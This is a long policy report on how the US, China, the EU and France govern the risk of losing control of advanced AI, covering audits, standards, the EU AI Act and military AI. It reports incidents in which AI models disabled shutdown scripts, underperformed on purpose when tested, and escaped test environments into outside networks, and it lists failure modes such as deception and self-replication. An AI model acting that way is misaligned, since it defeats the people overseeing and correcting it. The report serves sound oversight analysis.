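Clayton summed up the Force's reasoning by saying, "The risk of not being first is high." He argued that falling behind would increase both known and unknown dangers, particularly from adversaries, and that a country in the lead can better deal with them.

The argument is straightforward when the concern is a rival's lead. If China were first to build a model that could disable American networks, the United States would have to defend itself without having studied a comparable model of its own. The argument also has some force when the concern is misuse, because testers who see a capability early can warn hospitals and banks before criminals have it.

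The argument for building superintelligence first is much weaker when the risk is loss of control, because the first country to build a system that nobody can shut down is also the first exposed to it. A government that treats coming second as a grave danger will be reluctant to give up any of its lead to work on safety.

Scott Kupor made a related argument in an interview on 12 October, which MeriTalk reported. He said there was "no magical kill switch", because rivals would keep developing AI even if the United States slowed down. An American law cannot stop a Chinese laboratory, but if Chinese developers learn from American models, slowing American development would leave them less to copy. Trump's own June memorandum suggests they do, since it warns of rivals copying abilities through distillation.

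Kupor's point also applies only to a slowdown by one country and does not show that a joint limit would fail. The United States has agreed to a dialogue on AI with China, where the two could discuss such a limit. Verifying it would be a harder problem. Andy Burnham has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same international competition, and wants the G20 to agree on human control and independent checks.

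### Whether anyone can check

Democrats in Congress doubt that a task force can replace enforceable safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress. Josh Gottheimer, who has since introduced a bill for mandatory reviews of models, asked whether the Force would produce real protections or serve as public relations. Both criticisms reflect a practical problem with self-regulation. A company decides what outsiders see, so the public cannot check its claim that its controls work.

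Zuckerberg, by contrast, called the accord a "significant positive step" and thought the audits should give people more confidence that each laboratory's technology would work as intended.

Kupor accepted part of the criticism and said the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their safety work. He suggested that independent auditors report to company boards, while officials remain able to verify compliance and take enforcement action. But officials have also indicated that the Force will rely mainly on industry to manage risk. These positions are compatible only if the government can see enough of the auditors' work to know when industry has failed.

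Clayton expects oversight to develop "in dialogue", and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve handle risk. The accord is structured much like financial auditing, with internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of directors. But financial auditing is backed by law. Listed companies must file audited accounts, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a public board that inspects the auditors. Accountants also have detailed common standards. The accord has no comparable legal requirement and, so far, no comparable standards.

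The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI was slow to notice, shows why the method of an audit matters. An auditor who only confirmed that OpenAI had monitoring software might have approved its controls, while one who staged a harmless escape and timed the response would probably have found the weakness. Under the accord, either audit could count as an independent assessment, and the results would go to the company's board.

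Kupor also relied on product-liability law to make companies careful. He said that those who believe they are releasing products they cannot control should take their existing legal responsibilities seriously. Liability may well discourage a careless launch, but damages cannot remedy irreversible harm. Product liability also fits an escape during testing less well, because the company has not yet sold the model, although the victim might sue on other grounds.

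The most promising item in the reported charter is a narrower task, to examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. Such a requirement would not need agreement on how to measure alignment, and it would let officials compare what happened with what a company's auditors had reported. Congress would probably have to pass such a law, but the charter sends the Force's report to Trump and Wiles, who could choose not to share it.

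## China: human control and military modernisation

American officials who warn about coming second in AI usually mean second to China. The Chinese government has promised for years to keep AI controllable, and since 2024 an official standards committee has warned that AI might one day try to take control from people. Over the same period, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have been preparing for wars in which AI does much of the sensing, planning and fighting.

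### How the official wording changed

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It called for development to be "safe, reliable and controllable", a phrase broad enough to cover ordinary malfunctions. The risks it listed included lost jobs, invasions of privacy and damage to the norms of international relations, but not an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

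In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's diplomatic position. In it, China asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and major powers to be prudent about military AI. The initiative did not explain how people might lose that control.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, published in September 2024 by TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, warns that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". This warning comes last in a long list of risks, after discrimination and threats to the social order, but it is more explicit than anything in Britain's 2021 strategy or either American memorandum. The framework also tells readers to "prioritize the innovative development of AI".

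A year later TC260 revised the Framework, adding a warning that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence and end up "vying with humanity for control" (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, in the state newspaper China Daily). The committee also added a principle on preventing loss of control. Its proposed remedies included "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Hong Yanqing, a law professor who wrote an official commentary, interpreted the new principle as covering risks to human survival.

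The September 2026 version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), differs most from the others because it treats part of the danger as already present. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and of models that deliberately did worse once they detected a test. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. That example closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in, though the framework names no company there. The preface warns that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction might go beyond what people can foresee or control. Britain's AI Security Institute sent the British prime minister a similar warning two months later.

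The committee took these examples from industry reports. They show that Chinese officials follow the research closely, but not that any Chinese body has reproduced the results. Promoting innovation remains the first priority in version 3.0, as it was in 2024, and TC260 still lists foreign export controls on chips and software among the safety risks. An official could therefore cite the document to support either stricter testing or a faster programme to replace American chips.

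*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition in Chinese literature of the central term, AI "loss of control". It distinguished two meanings: a machine no longer works as its rules or users intend, or people can no longer manage it. A chatbot that invents a legal case fits the first meaning, but only the second comes close to an existential risk.

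### Which texts bind a company

Most of the strongest language appears in documents that nobody has to obey.

| Text | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Development plan, 2017 | State Council | Sets goals for government bodies |
| Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Internet regulator and six other bodies | Binding on services offered to the public |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Chinese government | Diplomatic statement |
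| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | TC260 | Guidance |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Internet regulator, economic planner and industry ministry | Instructions to developers, with no penalties reported |
| National standard on AI agent safety | In drafting | Mandatory once in force |

Guidance can turn into rules quickly in China. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, point out that TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first Framework. Standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force within a year of the Framework. The 2025 revision introduced five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious". In *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, SESEC expects this scale to lead to further standards. A system's level depends on how intelligent it is, what it is used for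 and how widely it is used.

China's rules on AI agents come closest to addressing loss of control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the guidelines of May 2026 name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. A longer version of the report, published in The Standard under the same title, adds that officials have begun to draft a mandatory standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, expects it to be the first of its kind in the world.

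China's 2023 measures require a company to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Britain and the United States have no equivalent power. The Chinese government has used it mainly to control political content. Sheehan and Singer expect content to remain the priority, although they see the attention to weapons and loss of control as a real attempt to prepare. Officials can block a chatbot because of its answers about Tiananmen Square, and in principle they could also block one that deceives its testers. But the assessment, like any check before release, would not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

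Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, which makes human control harder to guarantee. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users can remove the safeguards from such models and that the developer cannot repair every copy. The developer cannot use TC260's "one-click control" to switch off copies on other people's computers. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to analyse the July break-in after finding more restricted American models less useful.

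### Who studies the risk

TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. The committee has influence because the regulator can turn its advice into an order. Specialists from universities, state institutes and companies including Alibaba and Huawei helped with the 2025 Framework. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua, names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's data and technology centre among those that prepared the third version.

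The China AI Safety and Development Association represents China abroad. It was launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit as a counterpart to the British and American institutes. Its members are existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The association gives foreign governments a point of contact, but it has no authority over companies and, unlike Britain's institute, is not a single testing team inside government. There seems to be no published figure for China's spending on research into loss of control.

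*Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international report on AI safety (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), had a steering committee of fourteen. Four members came from Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and a fifth was Tse, whose group has offices in Beijing and Singapore. They took part as individuals, so their agreement does not commit the Chinese government, but their participation does mean that people who advise Chinese institutions know the foreign research well.

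Xi's words may carry more weight with officials than the researchers' do. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). TC260 repeated the list almost word for word in its September principle on loss of control. This could mean that the leadership takes the danger seriously, or only that the committee was copying Xi's wording. The draft standard on agents is better evidence of seriousness, because companies will have to spend money to meet it.

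### AGI or AI everywhere

Much of the evidence suggests that China's leaders care more about using existing AI throughout the economy than about being the first to build AGI. Americans who argue for racing often assume that China is trying to build AGI first.

In August 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", a programme to bring AI into industry, science, public services and daily life. It aimed for more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. In a January 2026 report on AI safety governance, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology described the programme's purpose as a cycle in which innovation and applications drive each other. In his Shanghai speech, Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and said that the "core smart economy" was already worth at least 1 trillion yuan,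 which was the 2017 plan's target for 2030 (though the two definitions may differ).

Supporters of the other reading can point to April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase usually means "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would describe an ordinary chatbot. Companies have been clearer that they mean AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that it was only a stage towards superintelligence. In an undated draft on global AI governance, Tsinghua University's AI governance institute and Alibaba wrote that large language models marked a leap towards AGI, which might change the balance of power between states.

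The two aims are compatible because a government can spend most of its effort on factories and hospitals while letting a few companies pursue AGI, then back those companies heavily if they get close. Chips limit that option for now. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, claimed in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were probably "many years behind", but he was defending his government's export controls at the time.

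On the public record, Chinese state policy is better described as applying AI widely than as racing to AGI. This is weaker evidence about whether a secret AGI programme exists, since a State Council document would not mention one. But it undercuts the claim that China has openly entered a race to AGI and that the United States has no choice but to compete.

### Preparing for "intelligentised" war

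Chinese strategists divide modern warfare into stages. Mechanised war depends on engines and armour, and "informatised" war on sensors and networks. In "intelligentised" war, AI helps commanders decide and lets machines act with less human direction. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". In October 2022, Xi told the party congress to develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster. Even the 2017 plan, mainly an economic document, called for AI to support military command, wargaming and equipment.

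These primary sources show what the leadership wants but contain little about cost or progress. They also show how separate the civilian and military sides are. TC260 wrote its first Framework's safety guidelines for developers, service providers and users, with no section for the armed forces. The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, so the internet regulator has no authority over it. The bodies that warned about loss of control could not stop the PLA from connecting an unreliable model to a targeting network.

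In a 2018 paper to the United Nations, China listed five features that define an autonomous weapon: it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed human expectations. The last three come close to describing a loss of control. But a weapon must have all five features to count. A drone that picks its own targets and obeys a recall signal would fall outside the definition, so China could support a ban on weapons that meet it and still build most of the ones that armed forces want. In 2024, China declined to endorse a non-binding text on responsible military AI that about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul.

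The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress describe a PLA concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", in which commanders would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in American forces and strike them. The reports rely partly on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check, and the Pentagon has a budgetary incentive to emphasise threats.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 343 AI-related contracts among PLA purchase records published in 2020, for uses such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and maintenance. They estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. In a 2025 study, the centre counted 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. Many of the regular winners were newer private companies and universities rather than state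 arms firms.

The researchers were American, but they worked from Chinese notices that other analysts can read. The notices probably leave out the most sensitive purchases, and a contract to develop a drone swarm does not prove that the swarm works. The spending estimate is less reliable than the list of what the army ordered because it required assumptions about purchases nobody can see.

Sam Bresnick, also at the Georgetown centre, reviewed 59 articles in Chinese journals in 2024 and found Chinese defence specialists worried about poor data, weak networks and systems that commanders could not trust. These worries are more about accidents than AGI, but they give the PLA a practical reason to keep people involved, since an officer who cannot predict what a system will do has little reason to rely on it in battle.

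### Talks with the United States

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November that year, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting, but they set up no inspections. Like Britain's promise, the commitment covers only the decision itself. It was still useful because officials on each side could quote it against any colleague who proposed automating a launch.

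The talks resumed in May 2026, when Donald Trump visited Beijing for the first of three meetings with Xi that year. In September, shortly before the next summit, Chinese and American negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The article called the exchanges candid and constructive.

By then, each government had begun to describe the other's AI as a danger. On 13 September Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten Chinese critical infrastructure. Two days later, a foreign ministry spokesman raised concerns about AI itself rather than an opponent's use of it. He called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026),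 and said no single country could find a solution alone.

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that both leaders had adopted Trump's term for the dialogue, but China's own statement called it an AI dialogue.

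The channel could be valuable in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might mistake this for the attack that Chen had warned about, and a prompt message from Washington could prevent retaliation. But Washington could send the message only after someone in America had noticed the escape, which took OpenAI days in July, and Beijing would have to believe that the escape was an accident. The channel therefore depends on a duty to report incidents, which the United States is only beginning to consider.

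Bessent described the plans for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Sharing test methods is risky, because a test that measures how well a model attacks networks can also help its owner improve it. Tests for deception or resistance to shutdown would be safer to share first, since neither government benefits if the other has a model it cannot control.

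Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. The two governments gave different accounts of what they agreed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays the Chinese version from Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but the passage does not mention military operations.

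If Bessent's account is right, the understanding is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also much looser. Neither leader has defined a "major" operation or said what the person involved must do. An admiral could order a thousand drones into the Taiwan Strait and leave them to choose their own targets, and a human would still have launched the operation. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Without a joint text, each government can later claim to have agreed only to its own version.

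It is also unclear whether the dialogue took place on time. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen before the end of November, and Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the White House could count that discussion as the promised exchange. But the published accounts of the trip do not describe a separate session of officials, name any delegates or mention any exchange of testing methods. Trump and Xi may meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

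## The European Union and France

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 leaves military AI to the member governments, much as China's internet regulator has no authority over the armed forces. The Act gives the European Commission, the Union's executive, power over the developers of the most advanced models, including the power to take a model off the European market. France has set up a well-funded defence AI agency and an evaluation institute led by its national security officials.

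### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The exclusion applies whether the user is an army, a spy agency or a private contractor.

The EU's AI Act excludes military AI, and legislators gave two reasons in a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede a law's binding articles. According to *Recital 24*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the passage, the Union's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. International law also already governs war, and legislators thought it a better framework for AI used with lethal force.

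Much depends on the word "exclusively", since armies and civilians often use the same software. The article and the recital lead to these results:

| Case | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Targeting software sold only to armed forces | No |
| A product sold for both military and civilian use | Yes, to the product, but not to what the armed forces do with it |
| A civilian product that an army adopts, with or without changes | Not to the army's use |
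| A military system later lent to the police | Yes, to the police use |

The third case comes from the end of the recital, which the German data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces. It matters most for frontier AI, because armed forces now buy much of their AI from companies that also serve the public.

Article 2(3) refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, while the Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models inside them. Mistral, a French developer, sells models to businesses and has had an agreement to supply the French armed forces since the winter of 2025–26. Mistral must meet the Act's requirements for any model it puts on the European market, whoever else buys it. But the Commission has no authority over which weapons or networks the army connects to the model, or over changes the army makes to its own copy. A model built for one army and never sold to anyone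 else would almost certainly be outside the Act, though the article doesn't mention that case.

### Long-term risk without the word AGI

The Act does not use the term AGI. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the Union's market and can spread widely. The effect may be on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

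The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (simple calculations) to train it. A common estimate of the number is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the threshold.

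Because the threshold is based on the computing power used in training, a developer can work out before training starts whether the rules will apply. This would be impossible if they applied only to "AGI". But computing power measures the effort of training and only roughly indicates danger. Through distillation, a smaller model can gain much of a stronger one's ability with far less computation. The Commission can bring such a model under the rules, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold should not be covered. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the threshold covered all the frontier models of the time.

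*Recital 110*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, connects systemic risk to loss of control. It lists major accidents and disruption of critical sectors, and describes risks that grow with a model's capabilities and can arise throughout its life. It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models, but it does not mention extinction.

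### What a developer must do about loss of control

The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risk, but gives little detail on how. Independent experts drafted a more detailed code of practice for the Commission and finished it in July 2025. Developers can show that they comply with the law by following the code or by other means. Most large developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

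CSET, the Georgetown research centre that counted China's military AI contracts, explains that every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyber attack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For loss of control, the Act and the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, together require roughly the following steps:

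1. Notify. The developer tells the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met the threshold or will do so.
2. Set limits in advance. It writes a safety framework that divides risk into levels, usually by what a model can do. At least one level must be beyond the model's current abilities, so that the developer has decided what to do before a model gets there.
3. Describe how control could fail. The possible causes listed in the code include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and AI that improves other AI on its own.
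4. Test the model. The developer has to look for dangerous tendencies as well as capabilities, and try hard enough to bring out abilities the model may not show at first. Outside evaluators must also test it, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, or holds the model back.
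6. Protect the weights against thieves and insiders, and against the model itself, which might try to copy them out.
7. Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The developer explains why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change its mind.
8. Watch the model after release and report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

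This is far more specific than anything in the White House accord and, unlike the accord, is backed by law. But in the fifth step, the developer still decides how much danger is acceptable, at least until the AI Office objects. The deadlines in the eighth step also start only when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI took days to notice the Hugging Face break-in, so even a two-day deadline would have produced a late warning.

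### The AI Office and its first requests

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds. There seems to be no published budget for the unit alone, but in 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help, with a separate contract for loss of control.

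The office's enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), the office can demand information, demand access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In Britain, by contrast, developers submit models for testing voluntarily.

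The Commission still prefers to begin with talks, which it calls its "first tool of choice". This is sensible while both sides are learning what a good risk assessment looks like, but a developer with a weak assessment can expect several conversations before it receives an order.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler is more likely to have seen the letters because his firm represents AI developers. More than 30 companies had to answer questions about copyright and training data, and developers of the most advanced models received separate questions about safety.

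In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the EU had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic over AI attacks. Both companies had already given the EU's AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin (2026), *AI must remain under human direction*. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

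The office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. In late July, however, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the first cases before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

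By late November the AI Office had apparently only asked questions. Three civil society groups, with supporters including Stuart Russell, had written to European leaders asking for the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the Union to be able to verify what developers tell it about their computing power and test results, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The second request is more useful for now, because the office can hardly justify a recall if it cannot check the facts itself.

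It is also unclear whether the law covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this puts tests outside the office's authority. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials, not to escapes. A better argument for the Commission is that systemic risk can arise at any stage of a model's life, so a developer that later sells the model has to show that it dealt with whatever went wrong in testing.

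Even that argument would not apply to a model that a company never sells. Another recital exempts some purely internal uses from the rules on models if those uses are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim the exemption for a system that only does AI research in its own laboratory, which is where recursive self-improvement would be most likely to start.

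On 9 October, the European Commission called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. According to the Commission, the panel discussed loss-of-control incidents, recursive self-improvement, and whether people can still monitor what models do. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has worked on existential risk at Cambridge for years.

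### European defence money

The Union cannot command its members' armed forces, but it can pay for research and lend money for weapons. The White Paper for European Defence, which the Commission and the Union's foreign policy chief published in March 2025, lists seven areas in which Europe needs stronger forces, including one that combines AI, quantum technology, cyber and electronic warfare. In May 2025 the member governments approved €150 billion in defence loans, which they can use for AI among other things.

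A defence roadmap followed in October 2025, calling for a European network against drones with an initial capability by the end of 2026 and full operation a year later. The network will need extensive automation, because a person cannot assess each drone in a large swarm before it arrives. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, also from October, covers defence and security as well as civilian sectors such as health and farming, and draws on around €1 billion from existing programmes.

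These documents mainly present AI as something Europe lacks and its rivals are buying. None of them assigns an office to study loss of control in military systems.

The EU's clearest limit on military AI is in the 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund, with €7.95 billion for 2021 to 2027. The regulation, which still governs the Fund's grants in 2026, bars it from supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of targets and the decision to strike, when the strikes are against humans. Early warning systems and defensive countermeasures can still receive funding.

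The Fund's rule is binding, which makes it stronger than most international statements on the subject, but it is narrow. A weapon only needs to allow for human control, so a drone with a manual mode that crews seldom use might still qualify. Software that attacks other drones falls outside the rule because it does not target humans. Member states can also use their own money to develop weapons that the Fund would refuse to support.

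### France's two institutions

The French government created the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. According to Indiplomacy, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, leads the institute jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. INESIA focused on security from the start, whereas Britain's institute moved towards security after more than a year.

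INESIA brings together four public bodies (LNE, 2025): the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, a group of government specialists in digital regulation, and LNE, a measurement laboratory that has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. INESIA is not a separate legal entity. Its members have plenty of relevant expertise, but the government does not appear to have published a budget for their joint work.

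INESIA's tasks are to analyse systemic risks to national security, support regulation, and test the performance and reliability of models. "Systemic risks" could well include loss of control, as the term does in European law. But the launch announcements emphasised trust and security, and INESIA has no power of its own to make a developer hand over a model. The AI Office has that power, so French testers probably have the most influence when they work through Brussels.

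The armed forces' AI agency, AMIAD, is better funded. The defence ministry created it in May 2024 and announced a budget of €300 million a year. It develops AI for the forces, runs classified computing facilities and manages the agreement with Mistral. Its purpose is to give French forces AI that they control, without depending on American suppliers.

On 19 June 2026 the defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared military AI an "essential security interest" of the nation. The Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) justifies the step by the need to be ready for a possible high-intensity conflict by 2030. Vautrin's phrase closely matches a clause in the European treaties that lets a government set aside Union rules, such as those on open competition for contracts, to protect its security in the arms trade. If France relies on that clause, it can more easily buy from French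 suppliers, and the Union will have even less influence over French military AI than the AI Act leaves it.

In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could change their own rules of operation and escape the chain of command. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders set their tasks and limits. This position comes closer to addressing loss of control than most defence policies do, because it covers weapons that stop obeying their own side. But the committee only advises, and, as in Britain, no French defence body seems to be specifically responsible for studying what would happen if a much more capable model resisted its operators.

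### Whether the exclusion is justified

The best argument for the exclusion is that the Union probably could not have passed the Act without it. The member states have never given the Union authority over national security, and a law that covered it might have failed in the negotiations or in court. Europe would then have had no binding rules for OpenAI or Mistral either.

There are practical arguments too. The AI Office's safety unit would need secret intelligence to judge whether a targeting system worked, and some governments would refuse to share it. Public registration suits software for hiring staff, but an enemy could learn from it what a weapon can do. Armed forces must also obey the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians whether or not a computer chose the target.

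Those laws, however, provide standards for judging an attack but do not specify how to test a model beforehand, how long an officer must spend checking its suggestions, or who must be told about a near miss. Many states that review new weapons do so in secret. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it does not fill these gaps because it excludes national defence.

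The exclusion also covers more than the army. A critic writing on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, argues that the national security exception departs from the case law of the Union's highest court and that the line between national security and ordinary public security is hard to draw. In 2020 that court held that a government ordering telecoms companies to keep data could not escape Union law just by invoking national security. The Act, by contrast, exempts both the state and private companies when they work for security purposes. A police force that wanted to avoid the rules on face recognition would have reason to describe its work as counter-terrorism.

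The main problem for long-term risk is that the EU's AI Act excludes military systems, where a loss of control could do the most damage. The Act requires a developer selling a model in Europe to assess whether the model might deceive its operators or resist shutdown. But once a defence ministry connects the same model to a targeting network, no European body can check whether the assessment still holds.

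Member governments could write comparable duties into their own defence rules, with inspectors cleared to see secret work, so the AI Office would not need to inspect weapons. They could begin with procurement, since the Act does not stop a defence ministry from requiring a supplier to hand over the safety report it wrote for Brussels and repeat the tests on the military version.

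## Four proposals: race, deter, prohibit or prepare

None of the governments covered so far has announced a state project to build AGI or banned superintelligence, though advisers, researchers and legislators have proposed each of these. Others have suggested that governments threaten to sabotage a rival's project, or prepare for a slowdown without yet ordering one.

### Race: a Manhattan Project for AGI

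In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the recommendation and examines how to make such a project less dangerous. Congress has done much less than the Commission asked. The Pentagon's steering committee can plan for AGI but has no money to build it.

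The case for a national project starts with the possibility that AGI brings a lasting advantage. If a short lead let one country automate its weapons research first, others might never catch up, and a democracy would have good reason to get there before an authoritarian rival. A government project might also be safer than leaving development to companies with little oversight, as happens now. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that it may be impossible to keep model weights from a determined state without government help. A project with no domestic competitor could also pause for a month without losing customers.

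In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the plan would invite an attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They picture a desert compound that satellites could easily find, staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. If the project succeeded, China would have to accept American dominance, and if the Americans lost control of their AI, China would be in danger too. Either way, China would have a reason to act before the project finished.

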